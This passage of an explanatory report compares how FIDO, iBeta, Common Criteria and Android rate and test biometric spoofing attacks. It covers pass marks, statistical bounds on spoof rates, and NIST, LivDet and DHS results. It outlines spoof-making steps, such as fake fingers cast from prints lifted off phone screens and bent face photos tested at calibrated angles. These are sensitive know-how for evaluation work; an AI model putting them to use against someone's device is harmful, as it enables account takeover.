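| Fingerprint examples | Fingerprint image printed on paper | Gelatin or silicone cast from an etched mould | High-resolution 3D print, model that reproduces sweat or veins |

A single factor at the higher level is enough to raise an attack to that level. Playing a video of somebody's face on a phone is no harder than displaying a photo, but a suitable video is harder to obtain, so FIDO puts the photo in Level A and the video in Level B. With fingerprints, the extra step of turning a flat image into a mould raises the attack from Level A to Level B.

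This rule can give a very different result from adding points. An attack that takes an expert one afternoon with ordinary equipment and public information scores 6 points, and one that takes a layman a month scores 4. Both scores are well within the Common Criteria guide's lowest band, but FIDO would put both attacks in Level C, the first because of expertise and the second because of time. In the points table, no single factor can move an attack out of the lowest band within one phase, because the highest score for any factor is 19.

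The Common Criteria example of a gelatin finger allows up to two weeks to find the golden fake, and anything over a week would mean Level C under FIDO's rule. But FIDO lists gelatin casts from etched moulds in Level B. That level makes sense for an attacker who already has a recipe, but not necessarily for one who has to find it. Because FIDO doesn't separate finding a recipe from using it, it is unclear which attacker its levels describe.

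FIDO also excludes the easiest kind of fake finger, for which the victim presses a finger directly into the moulding material. This was Matsumoto's first recipe, and the Common Criteria guide gives it one point against a reader without spoof detection. FIDO says it may add such moulds if these attacks begin to affect its products.

### iBeta's levels

iBeta's 2022 guide allows up to $30 of materials per species at Level 1 and up to $300 at Level 2. Level 1 represents a layman, while Level 2 assumes more knowledge and access to specialised materials and equipment.

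The guide gives no limit on how long the attacker may take. The four to six weeks it lists for Level 1 and six to eight weeks for Level 2 are the lengths of the laboratory's projects, not the time allowed for an attack.

A materials budget is simple to check but is a poor measure of skill. The materials for Matsumoto's gelatin finger, made from a lifted print, would cost a small fraction of the Level 1 budget, yet FIDO puts the same kind of fake in Level B because of the work involved.

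For faces, iBeta's levels also don't line up with FIDO's:

| Attack | iBeta | FIDO |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | Level 1 | Level A |
| Paper mask | Level 1 | Level B |
| Video of the person on a screen | Level 1 | Level B |
| Silicone mask | Level 2 | Level C |

iBeta tells customers that FIDO's Level B attacks are similar to its own Level 2 attacks, and gives latex masks as an example. In FIDO's 2025 rulebook, however, the masks in Level B are made of paper, and those made of more specialised materials belong to Level C. The difference affects what a customer gets, because FIDO laboratories test only Level A and Level B attacks. A product can therefore pass FIDO's test without ever facing a silicone mask, which is a typical attack in iBeta's Level 2.

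iBeta's test isn't harder in every respect. FIDO requires laboratories to tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology, and its test uses more species and more people. The numbered and lettered levels simply describe different collections of attacks, so neither can be translated into the other.

### How ratings drift

FIDO warns that an attack's level may change as information about it spreads. In August 2023, for example, it added deepfake videos made with cheap, readily available tools to Levels A and B. If the tool can animate a face from a single photo, the attack is Level A, because a photo is easy to find. If it needs several photos or frames from a video, the attack is Level B. Attacks that use more sophisticated deepfake tools remain in Level C.

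The description of Level C in the 2025 rulebook still includes a video that uses "sophisticated computer vision" to make a single photo blink, smile or speak. Level A now includes a video with the same movements, also made from a single photo, as long as the tool is cheap and easy to get. The tool determines the level, even though the camera may record much the same thing in both cases.

Better tools meant that a layman could carry out a new attack, so FIDO could count it as Level A without redefining a layman or extending the one-day limit. Definitions based on effort can therefore stay the same while the list of attacks changes. The drawback is that two products certified at Level A in different years may have been tested against different attacks, even if their certificates look alike.

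Ratings can also go up. BIO-iTC (2023), an international group that writes Common Criteria tests for biometric device unlocking, reviewed fingerprint attacks it calls curved attacks. It decided that they require more than Basic attack potential, which put them outside its current requirements. A rating can thus decide whether laboratories have to test for an attack.

### Room for judgement

The 22-point attack in the Common Criteria guide shows how much can depend on the evaluator. According to the description, the attacker needs sensitive information and has difficult access to the product during identification. The points table gives 7 and 10 points for these, but the worked example gives 5 and 6, apparently as values slightly below the full grade. With the full values, the total would be:

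22 + 2 + 4 = 28

The attack would then require Moderate instead of Enhanced-Basic attack potential, and the product would get a better rating for the same test result. This is one example in a guide, so it doesn't show how often evaluators disagree in practice. Measuring that would require several laboratories to score the same attack independently.

BIO-iTC has tried two ways of dealing with such differences. In its *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021), the group says that evaluations should produce comparable and repeatable results. According to BIO-iTC, an early draft of its test instructions gave each attack a rating that the evaluator "shall use". In a later version, BIO-iTC turned these ratings into suggestions. The evaluator may now change a rating to reflect the expertise or product knowledge that the attack actually took,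 but must report and justify the change.

Fixed ratings make it easier for laboratories to agree, but a rating may be wrong for a particular product, because a spoof that needs little skill against one scanner may need a great deal against another. Adjustable ratings can reflect that difference, but they let two laboratories assign different grades to the same attack. A customer would have to read the justification to tell whether a difference in grades came from the products or only from the evaluators.

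## How do certification laboratories run the test, and how sure is a pass?

The FIDO Alliance accredits laboratories to test biometric products and certifies the products that stay within its limits. Google sets the rules for Android phones, and manufacturers submit test results to show which security class a phone belongs to. Both programmes use 7% as their main limit on the spoof rate, but they measure that rate differently.

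FIDO runs two programmes. One certifies biometric components for authenticators, the devices that log people in to online services. The other certifies face verification for remote identity checks, in which software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Both use the same spoof test, with different pass marks. The rules are in version 4.1 of the rulebook, which the FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists as active.

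### A FIDO test, step by step

Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, the vendor submits the complete product, from the sensor to the software that makes the final decision, and sets the decision threshold. The laboratory uses the same fixed threshold for the spoofing and accuracy tests, so the vendor can't choose a strict setting for spoofs and a lenient one for genuine users. If the product comes in several versions, for example with different thicknesses of glass over the sensor, the laboratory and the vendor agree on which to test, and FIDO has to approve the choice.

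The laboratory recruits 15 people, with set shares for age and gender, and enrols them as ordinary users. It also collects what it needs to copy their traits, using the method each recipe assumes. If a recipe copies a lifted fingerprint, for example, the volunteer leaves a print on a surface.

Next, the laboratory selects six Level A and eight Level B species, including the four that it tailors to the product, and none from Level C. FIDO defines a species narrowly, so gelatin fingers made from two recipes count as two species, as do photos from two printer models. Some of the fourteen species may therefore differ only slightly. FIDO approves the selection and is supposed to keep the sets roughly equivalent between laboratories.

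The laboratory sends the vendor its recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing". The rulebook doesn't include a reason for this. Advance notice lets the vendor object to an unrealistic fake, but also train the detector on the materials that will be used in the test. Real attackers give no such notice, so a pass is weaker evidence of resistance than it would be if the vendor hadn't seen the recipes.

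The laboratory then makes one fake of each species for each person:

14 × 15 = 210 fakes

The laboratory must check that each fake is a usable copy, because otherwise the product would get credit for rejecting a badly made one. For a fake finger, the laboratory can score the quality of the fingerprint image it produces, or try it on another reader that has no spoof detection. If a fake wears out, the laboratory should make another.

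Finally, an operator presents each fake in ten transactions:

210 × 10 = 2,100 transactions, or 150 for each species

A transaction should take no more than 30 seconds, and the vendor sets the maximum number of attempts in it. The operator keeps presenting the fake until the product accepts it or the attempts run out. The operator should let the presentation vary naturally between transactions. The laboratory calculates the IAPAR per transaction, not per attempt.

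If the product doesn't react to a material at all, the rules allow the laboratory to stop after trying three fakes and record an IAPAR of 0%. The laboratory must state in the report that it stopped early, because that 0% is based on three people's fakes instead of 15.

### FIDO's pass marks

The product has to stay within the limit for every species:

| Certification | Limit for each species | Acceptances allowed out of 150 | Limit for all species together |
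|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticator, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | None |
| Authenticator, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | None |
| Remote face verification | 7% | 10 | 4%, or 84 out of 2,100 |

BioLevels are grades of certificate and are separate from attack Levels A, B and C. The plus sign means only that the laboratory tested accuracy, measured by false accepts and false rejects, on at least 245 subjects instead of 25. A product at BioLevel 1+ may still accept twice as many spoofs as one at BioLevel 2, so 1+ is not a step towards 2.

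For remote face verification, the overall limit is harder to meet than the per-species limit if a product is moderately weak against every species. Ten acceptances for each of the 14 species would total 140, but only 84 are allowed, an average of six per species.

FIDO's limits used to be much looser. A January 2018 draft required a rate below 20% for five of the six Level A species and three of the four Level B species, and below 50% for the remaining species in each level. A product could therefore have passed while accepting nearly half of all attempts with one easy fake and one harder fake.

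Version 2.0 lowered the limit on successful spoofs to 7% in August 2020, two years after Google adopted the same figure. It also set the limit on false rejects of genuine users at 5%, up from 3% in an early draft. In September 2021, FIDO added the 15% level as a separate certificate for weaker products. The remote face verification programme followed in 2024.

### Android's three classes

Android sorts biometric unlocking into three classes, which it used to call strong, weak and convenience. Android's test protocol gives these maximum spoof acceptance rates:

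| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species together | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level A species | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level B species | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Any single species | 40% (7% recommended) | 40% (20% recommended) | 40% (30% recommended) |

The class determines what the biometric can do. Class 3 can release the cryptographic keys that apps use to protect sensitive actions, such as payments. Class 2 can confirm the user's identity to an app but can't release those keys, and apps can't use Class 1 at all. Classes 2 and 3 also require a secure pipeline, so that an attacker who takes over the operating system can't read the biometric data or carry out a biometric injection attack.

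Android's limits for single species are much looser than FIDO's. Suppose that a laboratory tests a phone with FIDO's 14 species, and the phone accepts one Level B species 40% of the time and none of the others. If each species counts equally, the phone's rates are:

Level B: 40% ÷ 8 = 5%

All species: 40% ÷ 14 = 2.9%

The phone meets every mandatory spoof limit for Class 3. In a FIDO test, it would have accepted that species 60 times out of 150, almost three times the number allowed at FIDO's lower level. FIDO requires a 7% limit for each species at BioLevel 2, but Android only recommends it. Under the worst-species rule in ISO/IEC 30107-3, the phone's figure would be 40%.

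Android is stricter in another respect. Its face protocol includes 3D-printed masks, which FIDO doesn't test.

Class 1, the lowest class, exists mainly for convenience. Android's *Compatibility Definition Document* requires the manufacturer to warn users of the risks if a Class 1 biometric accepts more than 7% of spoofs. Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* reports that printed photos had fooled 133 of the 208 phones (64%) tested since October 2022 by Which?, a British consumer organisation. Which? also found that many Android phones, including models from OnePlus and Motorola, still lacked clear warnings during setup. The 64% is the share of phones that a photo could fool, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many phones exceeded their class limit.

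Fang writes in *Biometric authentication vs. AI threats* that Android requires an independent laboratory to measure the spoof acceptance rate for each device's compliance report. Fang works for Fime, a company that sells such tests.

### Looking for the weakest point

Android's protocol starts with a calibration phase, in which the tester looks for the conditions that make each species most effective. The tester then measures the rate. ISO/IEC's two-phase method similarly narrows down the fakes, but Android's protocol also has the tester search for the best way to present each one.

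To test a phone with a printed photo of a face, the tester takes a high-quality picture of the enrolled person in the same light and at the same distance as during enrolment. The tester then cuts out the printed face, bends the paper at the cheeks to suggest depth, and cuts eye holes in case the phone checks for blinking. Android's suggestions also include changing the lighting, smudging the lens and turning the phone sideways.

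The tester then searches for the best angle:

1. Hold the fake straight in front of the phone, 20 to 80 cm away.
2. Raise it in steps of 10 degrees, keeping the distance the same, and try to unlock the phone at each step until the fake leaves the camera's view.
3. Do the same downwards.
4. Move the fake 10 degrees to one side and repeat the whole vertical sequence, then continue in 10-degree steps on both sides.

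The position that unlocks the phone most reliably becomes the calibrated position for that species. People look down at a phone in their hand, so face recognition is often more permissive at a steep angle, and a test from straight ahead could miss that weakness.

Android recommends different materials for making fake fingerprints depending on the sensor, including gelatin, latex paint and wood glue. The tester has to make fakes from prints lifted off a surface, and may also use a mould that the finger's owner helped to make, which FIDO doesn't allow.

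In the test phase, the tester enrols at least ten people and makes at least ten attempts on each from the calibrated position:

SAR = successful unlocks ÷ (people enrolled × attempts per person) × 100

Calibration can change the result substantially. If a photo unlocked a phone half the time at one angle and never at nine others, an operator who spread the attempts evenly over all ten angles would measure a 5% success rate. An operator following Android's method would find the weak angle, test there, and measure 50%.

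The higher figure better indicates what a patient attacker could achieve if the attacker also has a phone to practise on. FIDO's tailored species serve a similar purpose, since the laboratory designs them around the product. However, FIDO's rules don't require a search for the best angle, and its advice to let presentations vary may lower the rate.

### What counts as a try

The two programmes also treat failed captures differently, when the sensor doesn't get enough data from a fake to attempt a match. FIDO counts the transaction as a failed attack because some products respond to a spoof by refusing to capture it. Android drops the attempt from the count.

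Suppose that an operator presents a fake 150 times. The product captures nothing usable on 50 occasions and accepts the fake on ten:

FIDO: 10 ÷ 150 = 6.7%

Android: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

The fake is within FIDO's 7% limit but over Android's. FIDO's method measures how often an attacker gets in, whatever the reason for the failures. Android's method prevents a clumsy tester from lowering the rate by holding the photo out of focus.

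FIDO's use of transactions can have the opposite effect. An Android attempt ends as soon as the phone unlocks or shows a message, but a FIDO transaction may continue through several attempts. If a fake succeeds in 3% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, its chance of success in a transaction of three attempts is:

1 − 0.97³ = 8.7%

The same fake would then pass Android's 7% limit and fail FIDO's. A 7% spoof rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also describes how the laboratory counted tries.

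### Is 7% too lax?

Android's limit drew criticism in 2023. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* summarised a Computerworld story arguing that the rate should be closer to 1% before Google calls a biometric strong. Frances Zelazny, chief executive of Anonybit, called the limit "very very high". Jay Meier of FaceTec called it "laughably bad" and said it "should qualify as fraudulent". Both companies sell biometric technology, and FaceTec's face recognition software competes with the systems built into phones.

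The critics have an interest in the matter, but their criticism can still be right. A phone that accepts 7% of spoofs and one that accepts fewer than 1% both belong to Class 3, so the class doesn't help a buyer choose between them. A manufacturer already below 7% also can't earn a higher class by improving further.

Google answered that manufacturers choose which class to build, and that it strongly recommends telling users the class and its risks. It didn't explain why the top class should allow 7%. Mohan's rationale in 2018 was that most fingerprint readers already scored about 7%. This shows that manufacturers could meet the limit, but not that phones are safe at that rate. Mohan also admitted that dividing biometrics into strong and weak was "a slight oversimplification". Google has since split the weaker products into two classes, but the overall limit for the strongest class is still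 7%.

Some of the disagreement may come from mixing up metrics. In 2023, Biometric Update described the 7% as an APCER, the detector's error rate, but Android's SAR covers the whole system. A 1% limit on APCER would therefore be stricter than a 1% limit on SAR. An earlier Biometric Update headline, *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication*, confused the figure with the false accept rate, which at 7% would let about one stranger in 14 unlock the phone.

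Google could easily write a 1% limit into its rules, but the usual tests are too small to show that a phone meets it.

### What ten out of 150 proves

Suppose a product accepts one species 10 times out of 150, the most that FIDO allows at the 7% level. The measured rate is 6.7%, but the true rate may be higher. If the laboratory repeated the test with new people and new fakes, it would probably get a different count.

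Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the true rate at which a product would have only a 5% chance of scoring this well or better. For ten out of 150, the bound is about 11%, so the laboratory can't confidently rule out any true rate below that.

The next table shows how likely a product is to pass at the 7% level, assuming that every try is independent and, in the last column, that the product is equally weak against all 14 species:

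| True acceptance rate | Chance of passing one species | Chance of passing all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 92% |
| 5% | 87% | 14% |
| 7% | 52% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 11% | Practically zero |

A product with a true rate of 7% for every species would almost never get a certificate, because it would have to be lucky 14 times. The vendor needs to get the rate down to about 3% to be reasonably sure of passing. The FIDO Alliance notes more generally that vendors aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance.

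A pass is therefore good evidence that a product isn't moderately weak against every species in the test, but much poorer evidence that it has no single weak spot. A product that stops 13 species every time and accepts the last one 10% of the time has an 11% chance of passing.

### The rule of three

A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. If the true acceptance rate is p, the chance that 150 independent tries all fail is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

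(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ 150 = 2%

The same shortcut, known as the rule of three, works for other test sizes. After n tries with no acceptances, the 95% upper bound is about 3 ÷ n, and the 80% upper bound is about 1.61 ÷ n.

Zero acceptances in 150 tries therefore can't establish that the rate is below 1%. That would take about 300 tries without an acceptance, twice as many as FIDO requires for each species. If Google or FIDO adopted the critics' 1% limit and kept the present test size, a product could pass with one acceptance in 150 tries, and the upper bound on its acceptance rate would still be about 3%.

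Accuracy results have the same limitation. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint component from Elan Microelectronics had a false accept rate of 0%, against a limit of 1%. At this level FIDO requires only 25 subjects, who form 300 different pairs. If the test used only that many, zero errors would put the 95% upper bound on the false accept rate at 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. That would support the claim that the component met the limit, but not that it never accepts a stranger.

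### Fifteen people, ten tries each

All these bounds assume that the 150 tries are independent, but the tries involve only 15 people and, unless some fakes wear out, 15 fakes. A fake finger that fools the sensor once is more likely than the others to fool it again, because the finger and the cast are the same each time. Android's protocol notes that a small share of people have fingerprints that are hard to recognise, and that face recognition may work differently across age groups, genders and ethnicities.

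Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of the same household. They use a correlation, ρ, to describe how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if tries on the same person are no more alike than tries on different people, and 1 if every try on a person gives the same result. With ten tries for each person, 150 tries are worth roughly as much as this number of independent ones:

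150 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

For a species that the product never accepted, the correlation makes a large difference:

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent tries | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 79 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 7% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

These values of ρ are illustrative. A laboratory can't estimate the correlation from a species that never succeeded, because all its results are the same. The laboratory would have to rely on other species or earlier tests.

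Ten acceptances may be spread across ten people or all come from one person whose fake worked every time. If fakes either always work or never do, the second pattern amounts to one success in 15, and the upper bound rises from 11% to about 28%.

Adding people would reduce this uncertainty more than adding tries on the same people. In 2021, FIDO instead cut the number of people in the spoof test from 25 to 15 and increased the number of Level B species from six to eight. The test now covers more kinds of fake but gives a less certain rate for each. That may be a sensible trade, since the laboratory can't measure a rate for a species it never tries.

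### A margin for strangers but not for spoofs

FIDO accounts for differences between people only in its accuracy test. To check the false accept rate, the laboratory samples its volunteers at random with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then samples each person's comparisons in the same way and calculates the rate. Software repeats this at least 1,000 times, a method called bootstrapping, and the product passes if at least 80% of the rates are below the limit. Because the method resamples people as well as their individual comparisons, the rates vary more if a few people cause most of the errors.

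The FIDO Alliance simulated a test with 245 subjects and 298,900 comparisons between different people. At the limit of 1 error in 10,000 comparisons, a plain count would have allowed 29 errors. The 80% rule allowed 23, so a product needed a measured rate of about 1 in 13,000 or lower to pass. A 95% rule would have allowed 17. The laboratory treats false rejects in much the same way.

For spoofs, the laboratory only compares the number of acceptances with the limit. Requiring an 80% upper confidence bound to meet the limit would reduce the acceptances allowed in 150 tries from ten to seven, and a 95% bound would reduce them to five. Both figures rest on the assumption that the tries are independent, and allowing for differences between people could lower them further.

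FIDO explains its spoof limit by saying that vendors already build in their own margin. It says the same about false accepts and false rejects, yet applies the 80% bound to those. FIDO doesn't explain the difference in its rulebook.

A buyer can't make the correction either without the vendor's help. The certificate gives the level and its limit, such as 7%. The laboratory's report gives the rate for each species, but it goes only to the vendor and FIDO, and only the vendor may share it further. A product that accepted no spoofs can hold the same authenticator certificate as one that accepted ten spoofs of every species.

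### Android's margin of error

Android recommends aiming for a margin of error of five percentage points. For a phone that scores exactly 7%, it says this corresponds to a true spoof success rate of 2% to 12%, or between one in 50 tries and about one in eight.

For this margin, Android recommends 385 tries per person. The number matches a standard formula for a 95% confidence interval:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385

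The two values of 0.5 assume that the fake succeeds half the time, which is when the result is most uncertain. At a rate of 7%, 385 independent tries would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so Android's range is too wide in that respect.

In another respect it may be too narrow, because the formula doesn't account for differences between people. With ten people, 385 tries each make 3,850 tries, which take about 32 hours at 30 seconds per try. These would measure very precisely how well the fakes work for those ten people but give much less information about other buyers of the phone.

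The 385 tries are also only a recommendation, and the protocol's minimum is ten tries on each of ten people. Seven acceptances in those 100 tries would give a measured rate of 7% and a 95% upper bound of about 13%, even if all the tries were independent.

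## What happens when attackers use something the test did not include?

The margin of error on a spoof rate covers only the kinds of fakes the laboratory made. If a product rejects one kind of gelatin finger 150 times out of 150, the result puts an upper bound on how often the product is likely to accept that kind of finger, but not on how often it would accept a finger cast in a glue that nobody tried.

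### No population of fakes

Spoof testers can't take a random sample of all possible fakes, because there is no fixed population to draw from. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST report on face spoofing, describe attack instruments (the fakes) as an "open-ended set". Their number and types depend on the attacker's effort and ingenuity, and on the countermeasures that developers build. The set therefore changes in response to testing, since attackers have a reason to look for a new fake once products reliably detect the old one.

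Suppose all the same that a laboratory could draw FIDO's 14 species at random from every fake within an attacker's reach, and that the product stopped all 14. The 95% upper bound on the share of species that defeat the product would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 19%

Nearly one species of fake in five might still work. Real laboratories choose species they already know how to make, so even this loose bound doesn't apply to their tests. But they can hide some known fakes from developers and measure how well the products detect them.

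### Prints from a phone screen

LivDet is an international competition for software that classifies fingerprint images as live or fake. Companies and universities submit the software, and the organisers supply images for training it. In 2015 the organisers began including test fakes made from materials that were not in the training images, and since 2017 they have kept the training and test materials completely separate, according to *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022).

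In *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021) also changed how they made the moulds. The training images came from 25 people, and all the fakes among them came from moulds that a volunteer had pressed a finger into. The test used 41 other people and new casting materials. The team made half of the test fakes from pressed moulds again. For the other half, it photographed a print left on a phone screen, cleaned up the image and printed it on a transparent sheet, which served as the mould. Both halves used the same new materials, and each had 2,460 fakes for each of two scanners.

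The table gives the APCER, the share of fakes that the software classified as live, for three of the ten entries in the competition's main challenge:

| Entry | Scanner | Pressed moulds | Phone-screen prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALD_A, University of Naples Federico II | Dermalog | 3.3% | 77.1% |
| JLWLivDetW, Hangzhou Jinglianwen Technology | Green Bit | 8.2% | 54.4% |
| LivDet21DanC1, Dermalog | Dermalog | 0.3% | 31.6% |
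| LivDet21DanC1, Dermalog | Green Bit | 25.4% | 3.3% |

On the Dermalog scanner, all ten entries missed more of the phone-screen fakes. On the Green Bit scanner, seven missed more and three missed fewer, so unfamiliar fakes aren't always harder to detect. Neither a developer nor a buyer could have predicted the direction of the change from the first column or from the error rate on live fingers. ALD_A, for example, wrongly rejected 0.15% of live fingers in one half of the Dermalog test and 0.12% in the other.

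On the Dermalog scanner, when ALD_A also matched prints against the owner's template, it accepted 1.4% of fakes made from pressed moulds and 20.7% of fakes made from prints left on phone screens. That is still a fifteenfold increase, and the second method needs only a phone the victim has touched.

These entries were not certified products, and 25 people is a small training set, although some companies, including Dermalog, added their own data. The results show how much a miss rate can change when one step in a recipe is altered, but not how often that happens to products on sale.

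Some face detectors have performed much better against an unfamiliar type of fake. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) ordered 28 stretchy nylon masks from an Etsy seller, each printed with somebody's face. They filmed people and mannequins wearing the masks, and ran the images through five academic detectors that had not been trained on such masks. They compared the detectors by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of genuine users rejected. When people wore the masks over the face, the average rate ranged from 2% for the best detector to 17% for the worst. When people wore them on the back of the head, it ranged from 4% to 28%.

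Each of these averages covers four versions of the same detector, trained on different combinations of public datasets. For the weakest detector, the standard deviation across the four versions was 32 percentage points, more than its 28% average. Some versions must have done well and others very badly, although none had been trained on nylon masks. A vendor who retrains a detector on new images may therefore change its resistance to fakes that are absent from both the old and new images.

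### NIST's undisclosed attacks

NIST has run the largest public test of this kind. In early 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 face spoof detectors, which NIST tested on about 20,000 images of nine types of attack and 21,000 images of genuine users. All nine types had appeared in public literature, so developers could have prepared for them, but NIST didn't plan to disclose which it had chosen. It wanted to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test, and pointed out that attackers don't advertise their methods. Afterwards, it named only the types that several developers could detect well.

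NIST tested detectors on six sets of impersonation attacks. The next table shows the share of attacks each detector missed when its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine images. The last column gives the results for one detector, from ID R&D.

| Attack | Best result from any detector | ID R&D's idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a tablet | 0% | 0% |
| The same, cropped to hide the frame and hands | 0.5% | 0.5% |
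| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 42% |

The middle column makes the industry look better than it is, because it shows the best result from 82 detectors for each attack. No buyer could get all of those results in one product. CyberLink's detector, the best on types 4 and 7, missed 18% of type 1 attacks. A buyer who saw only the results for photos and silicone masks would think idrnd-001 was nearly perfect, but it missed more than 40% of attacks of two other types.

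Silicone masks belong to Level C, FIDO's hardest level, but the best detectors caught them almost as reliably as photos. The effort needed to make a fake is evidently a poor guide to how well software will detect it. Ngan and colleagues also found that every detector's error rate rose when cropping removed the edge of the paper or tablet from view, which suggests that the software had partly relied on the edge instead of the face.

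Developers could also submit software to detect evasion, in which people try to avoid being recognised. The best evasion detector missed 62% of the same 619 type 4 images, while the best impersonation detector missed 13%. The miss rate for the same fake can therefore differ greatly depending on which kind of attack the software is designed to detect.

NIST's test covered only software that judges a finished image, so its results don't apply to the many phones that have depth sensors or infrared cameras, or to identity checks that ask users to turn their head. When NIST added the scores of four of the more accurate detectors, the combined score beat the best single detector on every type of impersonation.

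### Homeland Security's tests of identity checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested complete products for remote identity checks, including some that interact with the user. In the first round, it tested 21 systems from different vendors with more than 1,200 attacks and about 660 volunteers. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that four systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of printed photos and screens, and the worst missed 88%.

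DHS sorted its attacks into three classes. Facephi, one of the vendors, describes Class A as prints and images on screens, Class B as paper masks and video replays, and Class C as sophisticated attacks that need specialised hardware and a large investment. To meet DHS's benchmark, a system had to miss less than 3% of attacks. DHS tested six active systems, which ask the user to do something, each on two kinds of phone. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that ten of these 12 combinations met the benchmark for Class A, but only six did for Classes B and C.

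DHS ran a second round in 2025, and the results came out in March 2026. Three of six active systems met its limit on missed attacks, compared with only one of 12 passive systems, which need no action from the user, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The passive system that met the limit, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. The two rounds had different entrants and thresholds, so the lower pass rate doesn't prove that products got worse.

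One of the passive systems that failed had blocked every Class C attack, so its misses must have come from the easier classes. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* identifies the system as a product of the American company Aware. A laboratory would have passed this system if it had tested only the most elaborate fakes, on the assumption that a product able to stop those would also stop simpler ones.

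Some vendors published their own results, but DHS withheld the vendors' names, so outsiders can't check whether the systems that failed held certificates from FIDO or a test laboratory. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of how well a certificate predicts resistance to fakes made by people other than the original testers.

A test also leaves out some conditions, such as particular lighting or phone models. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers on three phone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial detectors. Seven of the nine kept wrongful rejections below 3% on all three phones in office lighting, but only one did in dim light. One detector wrongly rejected almost nobody in office lighting but 66% of people photographed in dim light on an iPhone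 14.

That experiment included no attacks, so it gives no spoof rates, but its results do bear on them. A bank whose customers can't get through in the evening may ask the vendor for a looser threshold, which would let in more fakes than the laboratory measured.

### Attacks that bypass the camera

All these fakes have to be shown to a sensor, but a biometric injection attack bypasses the sensor. In a remote identity check, for example, an attacker can play a deepfake video through software that the bank's app recognizes as a camera. The picture has no paper edges or screen glare because no paper or screen was held up to a camera.

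Remote checks are especially exposed because the attacker owns the phone or computer that supplies the images. Ngan and colleagues note that a virtual camera on a personal device is hard to distinguish from a physical one. For phone unlocking, by contrast, Android's two stronger biometric classes require a secure path from the sensor.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 and NIST's test both exclude injection attacks, so a product that does very well on either test may still accept an injected video. Better spoof detection may also make injection more common. Kévin Carta of CLR Labs, a test laboratory, argued in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good detectors easily recognise a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a motive to bypass the camera.

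Injection is also easier to repeat, because an attacker who has found a way to feed data into an app can run the same attack many times, while somebody has to put on a mask or hold up a photo for each attempt. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) make this point in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, published in July 2026. A small acceptance rate therefore matters more for injection than for masks.

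Good figures on how common these attacks are have been scarce. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* reported in February 2025 that many identity verification vendors had seen a rise. A market report and buyer's guide by Goode Intelligence and the trade publication Biometric Update gives the most specific number, a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. Vendors of defences benefit from alarming figures, and the guide's readers are their potential customers. The forecast also covers attacks whether or not they succeed, so it can't show how often certified products fail.

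### Tests for injection

In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), the first specification for testing defences against such attacks. In July 2026, Biometric Update still described it as the only formal specification of its kind in operation.

An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European one. The draft attached to ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) separates the method of injection from the instrument. The method is how the attacker gets data into the system, such as through a virtual camera, and the instrument is the data itself, such as a deepfake video. A product can defend against the method by detecting virtual cameras or securing the connection to the real camera. It can defend against the instrument by looking for traces of manipulation, or by asking the user for an unpredictable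 movement that a prepared video won't contain.

Some spoof detectors can help with the second task, so the draft lets a product count them among its defences. It leaves spoof testing to ISO/IEC 30107 but requires tests on genuine users. Evaluators would grade attack potential by much the same factors as for spoofs, and would again score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it.

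The project needed specialists in both biometrics and information security, so ISO set up a joint group, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. Members approved the project in a vote that closed in December 2024. The plan was to have a draft ready for a formal international vote by January 2026 and to publish the standard in July 2027.

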